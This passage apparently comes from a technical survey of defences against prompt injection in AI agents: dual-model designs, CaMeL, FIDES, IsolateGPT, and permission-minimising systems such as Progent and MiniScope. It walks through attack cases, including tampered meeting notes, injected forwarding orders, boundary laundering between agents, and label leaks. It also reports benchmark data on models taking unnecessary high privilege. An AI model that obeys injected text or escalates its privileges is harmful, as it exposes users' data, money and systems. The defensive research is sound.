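A measured rate of successful attacks applies to the particular model, tools and attacks tested. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model controlled a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that in coding tests of a later model, Opus 4.8, an attacker that adapted its approach succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards.

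Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all the situations an agent might meet, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample is not random, because it cannot include attacks that people have yet to invent. Christodorescu and colleagues cite one detector that was almost perfect against existing attacks but had a structural weakness that new attacks could exploit. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

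TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the rate is not the probability that a given company will suffer a breach. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent can access and what other defenses are in place.

Deterministic mechanisms also fail, and Chromium's sandbox has never guaranteed protection against kernel bugs. But programmers can fix such a bug once they find it, and can often show that the same attack no longer works. Retraining a model makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not show that a reworded version will fail. David C therefore advises designers to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable after they add safeguards outside the model, the task may not suit a language model.

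## Separating the model that reads from the code that acts, 2023–2026

The divided OpenSSH server read strangers' messages in a process without dangerous permissions and kept those permissions in a second process that never read from the network. Since 2023, several groups have divided AI agents in a similar way. A model that reads a stranger's email may follow instructions in it, so these designs give tools only to parts of the system that do not read the email.

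Researchers at Google DeepMind illustrated the idea with a request that is a good test of all these designs. A user asks her agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. Suppose other people can edit the notes, and one of them is an attacker who wants the document.

### Two models and a controller

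Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three parts:

- The *privileged model* reads the user's request, plans the work and decides which tools to use. It never sees untrusted text.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumed that it might "go rogue at any moment".
- The *controller* is ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores the results and passes messages between the models.

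The privileged model refers to each stored result by a name, much as an algebra student manipulates x without knowing its value. Bob's document would go out like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the meeting notes. The controller stores them as $NOTES and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the document's name and Bob's address. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model, and stores its answers as $NAME and $ADDRESS.
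3. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the document called $NAME and email it to $ADDRESS. The controller fills in the real values and runs the tools.

If the notes contain an attacker's order to delete all the user's files, the quarantined model may try to obey it but has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model, which can delete files, never reads the order.

Willison's one exception lets the privileged model see an answer from the quarantined model if ordinary software can check that it belongs to a fixed set of categories, because such an answer cannot contain an instruction.

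He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design. The user can also let such text through by pasting a stranger's words into her request. A malicious summary might also persuade her to copy private data to the attacker's website.

### The wrong address

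The attacker can steal the document without changing the privileged model's plan. He replaces Bob's address in the notes with his own, or adds an instruction that makes the quarantined model return his address. The controller then follows the plan and sends him the document.

Willison's design protects the agent's *control flow* (the choice and order of its tool calls) but not its *data flow* (the values that pass from one step to the next, such as an address). OpenSSH's monitor could check a password from the child process against its own database, but Willison's controller has nothing to check the address against.

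### CaMeL

DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified this gap and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, a language that models write well. For Bob's document, the program might be:

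```
notes = get_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches labels to each value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the address is untrusted because the notes are. (CaMeL's designers call these labels "capabilities", but they are information-flow labels like Denning's, and holding one does not give a program access to anything.)

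Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Suppose the policy allows send_email only if the recipient is trusted. CaMeL sends the email if the policy already lists the address in the notes as trusted, but stops and asks the user if the address is the attacker's.

The attacker might instead keep Bob's address and replace the document's name with that of the user's tax return. A policy on who may read each file would block this, because Bob is not allowed to read the tax return. The attacker could still make the agent send Bob the wrong file, as long as it is one he may read.

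Dividing the work between two models also improves privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's computer, and the company that runs the privileged model would never see the notes.

Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Its designers said they had not fully solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and a user asked for approval too often may start to approve everything.

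### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before anything reads the notes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses a tool call, sees the result and then chooses the next.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from two sources is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a budget, the readers of a report based on both are

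{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

FIDES treats a model's answer as influenced by every part of the prompt, because the parts that actually influenced it are hard to identify. One untrusted email in the conversation would make every later decision untrusted, and the agent could do very little. To prevent this, FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable whenever the result has a more restrictive label than the conversation. The planning model receives only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about the contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

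In the example of Bob's document, FIDES stores the notes and the quarantined model's answers in variables. Under a sensible policy, an email's contents may depend on untrusted data but its recipient must be trusted, so FIDES blocks any email to an address taken from the notes. The planning model could instead look up Bob in the user's address book, if the address book is labelled trusted.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from a list of eight documents carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker cannot fit an instruction into three bits, so a policy may let the planning model read the answer and act on it. The attacker can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong document.

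Costa and colleagues proved that label tracking of this kind can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which prevents the agent from copying private data to people who may not read it. The agent can still reveal private information through its choice of actions, for example by writing to a public file only when a private answer is yes. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

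### IsolateGPT

While CaMeL and FIDES separate trusted data from untrusted data, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates applications, which may come from companies the user has no reason to trust. It gives each application its own process, memory and language model, borrowing the idea of process isolation from systems such as Chrome. Applications can communicate only through a central hub, where ordinary software passes the messages.

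Suppose Bob's document is in a cloud drive. The hub chooses the mail application and starts it. The mail application asks the hub for a way to fetch files, and the hub replies with the required request format. The mail application then sends its request through the hub, and the drive application returns the document the same way. By default, the user must approve three of these messages. The hub warns her if the plan it made before either application ran did not include the exchange. She can save her choices to avoid repeated questions.

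If a malicious email contains instructions for the mail application to collect other files from the drive, the user has a chance to refuse. But Wu and colleagues did not try to stop an injection from taking over a single application, so the same email could still misuse the mail application's own permissions. Fixed formats help with dates and numbers, which software can check, but much less with free text, which the user has to inspect herself.

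In tests on ordinary requests, IsolateGPT could do everything an undivided version could. It took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the requests.

### Measuring success and security

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*. It simulates four settings: an office with email, a calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's goals, such as getting a security code by email. It pairs each task with every goal in the same setting, which gives

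40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

AgentDojo puts the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read during the task. Ordinary code then checks what happened, for example whether money has moved, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model acting as judge. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds.

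Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a version of AgentDojo with 36 attacker goals. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks, counted after the researchers checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
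| Undivided, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the undefended agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%. An undivided agent with policy checks completed 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. Hiding data without checks was not enough, because the planning model could open a variable and act on what it read.

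Costa and colleagues described the overall loss as modest, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 84% to 50%. The loss was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at using the variables. Without policy checks, FIDES came within about six percentage points of an undefended agent when both used o1.

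The zero in the last row also depends on how the team set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were bound to cover every attack. An administrator who labels a company's data has no list of attacks to work from. The team also did not count attacks that altered text but did not change the agent's actions or leak private data.

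CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are turned on. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, which the checks are meant to limit.

### Leaks between the parts

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for private data to escape CaMeL's labels. One comes from a puzzle that Denning discussed in the 1970s. Suppose a program uses two variables, tmp and rich, which both start out true and public. It then takes three steps:

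1. If the user's bank balance is above a certain amount, set tmp to false.
2. If tmp is true, set rich to false.
3. If rich is true, send an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, step 1 changes `tmp`, and CaMeL labels `tmp` private. The condition in step 2 then fails, so the program doesn't change `rich`, which stays labelled public. Step 3 therefore appears to depend only on public data, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, no email goes out, so the outsider can tell whether the balance is high.

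An attacker could use this leak only if the agent's plan contained steps like these, and CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan without reading the attacker's text. The leak still shows that the labels do not track every flow of information.

The other leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that can try again when CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt. Nothing tracks what this loop reveals. Each attempt may reveal only one bit, through whether the policy blocked it, but repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret.

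Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They proved that private inputs cannot change the probabilities of a program's public outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorem covers agents that write and run new code. Programmers must use a command called endorse to treat an untrusted value as trusted, so a reviewer can find every exception.

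On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem's guarantee covers how labels spread, but developers still have to choose the right labels and policies.

A larger gap appears when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The database contained an attacker's instruction to also send the applications to an outside email address.

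The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data and kept it from their planning models. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applications to him. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. For the same reason, Willison had warned in 2023 against passing one model's output into another's prompt.

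Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, without any security policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against undefended agents, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Separate protection stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks, but not the one designed to cross the boundary. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

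### Six patterns

Not every agent needs a system as elaborate as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues described six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text cannot make it take a harmful action. They doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what an agent can do.

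| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and may not see their results | Get the model to choose the wrong action, if he writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Text that the agent reads may not add or change steps in its plan | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not see the others or use harmful tools, and may pass on only a restricted answer | Get his own document misclassified |
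| Dual LLM | The model that plans may not read untrusted text, and the model that reads it may not use tools | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | Text that the agent reads may not add steps to a program the model has already written | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimization | The user's request may not remain in the prompt when the model writes its reply | Influence the actions chosen before the request was removed |

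The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files and emails them to an accountant. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. A malicious file can cause the agent to send it to the accountant, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice, but it cannot cause the agent to send any other file.

The context-minimization pattern protects against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the request before the model writes its reply, so the instructions cannot affect the price it quotes.

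### False summaries and vague tools

None of these designs prevents an injected instruction from making a summary false, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge for FIDES. They reply that a stricter policy could also require the contents of every tool call to be trusted, but an agent under that policy could not forward a summary of a stranger's email.

The planning model can also make mistakes without being attacked. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so GPT-4o guessed from the size of one payment that it was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the model had looked only at trusted amounts and dates. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, states the assumption that the user, the planning model and the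 tools' code are trusted. The planning model is therefore still part of the trusted computing base for doing the task correctly, even though the policy checks do not depend on it.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the checks also need tools whose effects are clear. A call to send_email specifies the recipient and the attachment, but a mouse click does not, and a command written by the model may not.

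### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

The hardest requests are those where the user wants untrusted text to determine what the agent does. For "Send Bob the document he asked for", the steps are known in advance, and only values such as which document to send depend on what the agent reads. For "Do whatever Bob asked for in our last meeting", the steps depend on it too. By the classification Costa and colleagues used, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a plan that depends on data the agent reads, most of them in the banking and Slack settings.

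CaMeL can handle some of them by including several branches in its program. The notes can determine which branch runs but cannot add one. FIDES can have the quarantined model choose from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. Both approaches require the planning model to specify the right options before it has any information about what Bob wants.

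Costa and colleagues expect better planning models to help, especially if the models know the labels and policies and can look for a plan that satisfies them. But they counted many of FIDES's failures as correct behaviour. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES reads the file but refuses to make the payment, because anyone who could edit the file could have chosen which account receives the money.

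## Limiting an agent's permissions to its task, 2024–2026

Alice tells her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent needs permission to find that email, but the other permissions it needs depend on whether the list calls for a summary, a meeting or a payment.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent, and acknowledges that this minimum is often unknown in advance. Researchers have variously left the estimate to a language model, a solver that works from published permissions, or administrators who write general rules.

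The permissions that services offer are often too broad for a single task. Agents usually reach a user's mail or calendar through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. The service issues a token with one or more *scopes*, each of which permits a fixed group of operations. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, without restricting details such as the recipient. A token issued for one transfer therefore also permits transfers to other recipients.

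Developers also contribute to excess permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that teach an agent to do particular jobs, and found that 6,590 (nearly 10%) were over-privileged.

### Rules written by a model

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each task and ordinary software enforce it. Each rule names a tool and may set conditions on its arguments. Alice's list turns out to ask for a summary of her recent emails, posted to her Slack account. By the end of the task, the policy looks like this, slightly simplified:

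```
allow search_emails   when sender = "alice" and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It builds up the policy as the agent works:

1. The model reads Alice's request and the list of tools. Its first policy allows only the search for her email.
2. The agent finds the email. The model proposes three more rules, for reading recent mail, looking up Alice's Slack name and sending Slack messages. These would allow new calls, so they need approval.
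3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name. The model restricts messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to him. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, that rule needs approval too. Without it, the call fails.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent changes P to P′ automatically only if

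A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If it finds one, the change needs approval, even if the new policy also removes other permissions. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

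The guarantee does not block attacks that the last approved policy already allows. In step 2, Alice approves Slack messages to anyone. If hostile text then caused the model to restrict messages to the attacker's name instead of hers, Progent would treat the change as a narrowing and apply it automatically.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and they report that the agent still completed about as many tasks. Progent approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the low rate is evidence that the model wrote good policies but only weak evidence for the value of monotonic confinement. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies instead.

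On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Progent also can't stop an attack that needs no extra permission, such as one that makes Alice's summary false.

### Computing the smallest set

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the language model out of the decision about permissions. The agent submits the calls it plans to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that permits them all. The cost of a scope v is the number of operations it permits. If xᵥ is 1 when the solver chooses v and 0 otherwise, the solver minimises

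Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

subject to the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call.

Suppose a task needs two operations. Scope A permits the first and four others, scope B permits the second and four others, and scope C permits both and four others. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation gives A and B, which together permit 10 operations if none overlap, whereas C alone permits six. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

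MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes she has not already granted. She can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps her real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that her grants permit.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user lets an agent read her mail so that it can answer an invitation. The invitation contains an instruction to delete the email after replying, so the agent's new plan requires full access to her Gmail account. She can notice this and refuse, but then the agent doesn't send the reply she wanted.

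Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared their solver with language models asked to choose the least permission. Measured against the solver's own answers, commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open models 20–34%. The solver also identified six connectors in actual use that had more permissions than necessary. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. The evaluation covered the size of the grants, speed and user effort, but not how often attacks succeed.

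MiniScope does not restrict what an agent does within a scope. Once an agent may send mail, MiniScope does not check the recipient, though a Progent rule could. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that derives permission for specific operations, including their details, from the user's sentence. In the paper's benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a sentence can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended.

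### When there is no smallest set

A solver that minimises a numerical measure always returns an answer, but the answer may depend on the measure chosen. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built tasks from the structure of the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, and looked for the smallest set of permissions sufficient for each task.

For 29.8–33.3% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, two or more sets of permissions were sufficient and each permitted something the others did not, so there was no single smallest set. The figure for Google was 3.2%. These rates describe the published tables, and nobody knows how often deployed agents meet such tasks.

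For example, two of Google's scopes allow a program to read the details of a project in BigQuery, a database service:

| Scope | Operations permitted | Services covered | Can it change data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | No |

Counting operations, as MiniScope does, favours the first scope. An administrator worried about damaged data would prefer the second, but one worried about secrecy might not.

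Microsoft also rates permissions on a scale from 1 to 4, but permissions with the same rating often differ in how many kinds of request they cover. For example, two permissions let an application list and create OAuth grants. Microsoft rates both at 4, though one covers 355 kinds of request and the other covers 11.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among permission grants that were each sufficient for the task. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers.

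### General rules set by an administrator

Ji and colleagues' framework, SEAgent, applies an administrator's rules instead of calculating the minimum permissions for each task. The administrator labels every agent, tool and database in advance and specifies how information may flow between them. SEAgent records these flows as a graph while the agents work. When an action would complete a path that a rule covers, SEAgent blocks the action, allows it or asks the user. As under Bell and LaPadula's mandatory rules, the program that handles the data cannot change the policy.

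Ji and colleagues describe a smart home where guests can leave messages and the owner's agent can open the front door. A guest might leave a message telling the agent to let him in. A rule could block any path from a guest's message to the command that opens the door, without anyone having to predict what the owner will ask for next.

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on the benchmarks, which covered prompt injection, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and agents that trick other agents. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer. These results come from a single preprint and depend on the tools being trustworthy and everything being labelled correctly.

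Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to. Other experiments, such as ToolPrivBench (discussed below), contradict this assumption.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Most systems show the model a tool and then decide whether to allow each call. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which instead hides risky tools from the model until the task requires them and a trusted step has authorised their use.

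Each tool's description lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. If a user asks her agent to summarise an email, the agent is not shown the tool for sending mail, because the task doesn't require it. If she asks the agent to reply, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

RACG also looks for a safe route to the goal by minimizing a total score. Each step adds 1, plus a penalty of λ for a medium-risk tool or 4λ for a high-risk tool. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step adds 1 + 8 = 9, so RACG chooses a safe route of up to eight steps over it.

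Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with simulated tools. The agent was a simple program that obeyed an injected instruction whenever the tool it named was visible.

| Method for choosing visible tools | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Match keywords in the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
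| Show only tools that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Show only the next useful tool | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

With λ = 0.5, the penalty is too small to steer RACG away from some dangerous shortcuts. RACG then plans to use the shortcut but still hides the unauthorised tool, so the agent cannot continue. Half of the tasks that legitimately required a risky tool failed.

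With each of seven commercial and open models, 25% of attacks succeeded under the next-useful-tool method and none under RACG. The test usually forced the models to choose from the tools they were offered, so these identical results are little evidence of how well the models resist injection. The results come from a single preprint and depend on attackers being unable to forge authorisation. RACG failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed.

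Even when authorisation is genuine, an agent can misuse a tool once it can see it, for example by sending a reply to the wrong address. Systems that hide tools therefore still need to check calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent could use but did not, by default, authorise each call.

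### One part proposes, another approves

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies something close to Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software, and the implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, few enough for a person to inspect.

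An approval applies only to the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor can use it only once. Jing added both conditions after tests exposed flaws in earlier versions. In the first version, an agent could get approval for one file and then replace it with another before execution, much as a program could change a file name after Janus had checked it. A later version let agents reuse old approvals.

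The benchmark has 313 cases, including normal work, openly dangerous commands, disguised dangerous commands and attempts to tamper with approvals. When the agent could run commands directly, 98.3% of attacks succeeded. With the gate and the other checks but no operating-system sandbox, 30.8% succeeded, and adding the sandbox reduced this to 7.7%. The full system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

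Jing also tested three language models without this software, telling them to require approval before any dangerous action. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. When Jing repeated a case with the same model and settings, the decisions agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time.

The 7.7% figure comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox and got a similar overall rate, 7.6%, but individual attacks often had different outcomes in the two. These results come from a single preprint by one author, who also wrote the test cases.

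### Agents that choose too much privilege

Some agents use more privilege than they need even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as coding, healthcare and government. Each scenario gives the agent three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege tools, any one of which is enough to complete the task. To answer a question about a meeting, for example, an agent could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that searches the user's entire workspace.

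The agent has up to five turns. Low-privilege tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent can then try again, switch to another low-privilege tool or move to a high-privilege one. Yang and colleagues count a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient. The reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was unclear. Discarding them makes the results easier to interpret but excludes the kind of ambiguity that Xu found in real permission tables.

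The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model used unnecessary privilege. The overall rates combine the published rates for five types of risk, weighted by the number of scenarios. In *authority escalation*, the agent uses something like an administrator's account, and in *scope expansion* it affects more users or systems than the task requires.

| Model | Overall | Authority escalation | Scope expansion |
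|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 72.7 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | 49.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 42.4 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 27.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

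Errors had a large effect on which tools GPT-5.2 chose. It chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only five cases, but did so after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 cases and after trying two in 35. A third low-privilege tool was still available, but the errors seem to have led the model to switch to a more powerful one.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its unnecessary use of privilege. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate benchmark fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, another small model, unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

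Telling models to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry before escalating helped, but less once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues then trained models on examples of cautious choices, followed by reinforcement learning that penalised early escalation. This reduced the rate at which Qwen3-8B took unnecessary privilege from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities. At that rate, the model still needs an external limit as well.

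### Dangerous combinations

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft.

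Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, extends the idea beyond theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to read untrusted content, access private data, and send messages or make changes, Meta recommends supervision, for example by a person who approves the agent's actions. An agent that summarises a user's mail can read both strangers' messages and private ones, provided it cannot send or change anything. Alice's to-do list involves all three capabilities, because the agent reads emails from strangers and posts to Slack.

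The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to predict the details of a task, but an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Willison objected that an agent can do damage without access to private data if it processes untrusted input and can change things.

A rule about combinations of permissions also has to cover agents that work together. If one agent can read mail and another can post on the web, together they can leak a message that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking how permissions combine across a company's agents before deployment. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a maximum set of permissions for each role with an estimate of what the current task needs and a list of prohibited combinations.

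### Asking the user

Nearly all these designs rely on a person to decide when the software cannot. Zhu and colleagues describe several arrangements in use. Claude asks for approval before every call to a tool that the user has added through a custom server, which the researchers say often leads to decision fatigue. Codex asks only about riskier actions, such as using the network. When a user connects her mail to ChatGPT or Claude, she approves a set of permissions once, and later calls need no confirmation. People who build their own agents often grant them full access for convenience.

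Better policies can reduce the number of questions users must answer. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo required approval. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Neither figure measures whether a real person would read the question.

Phone users have often ignored or misunderstood permission warnings. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to Android's warnings during installation, and that only 3% of people in an online survey could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. An agent's approval prompt, by contrast, appears during a task the user has just requested. That timing might help users judge the prompt, or it might make them more inclined to click "allow" and get on with the task.

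In Progent's tests, careful review stopped the few attacks that still succeeded when Progent approved everything, but this assumes the reviewer would reject any rule that allows payments to anyone or names an attacker's address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

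### Fixing the policy before reading

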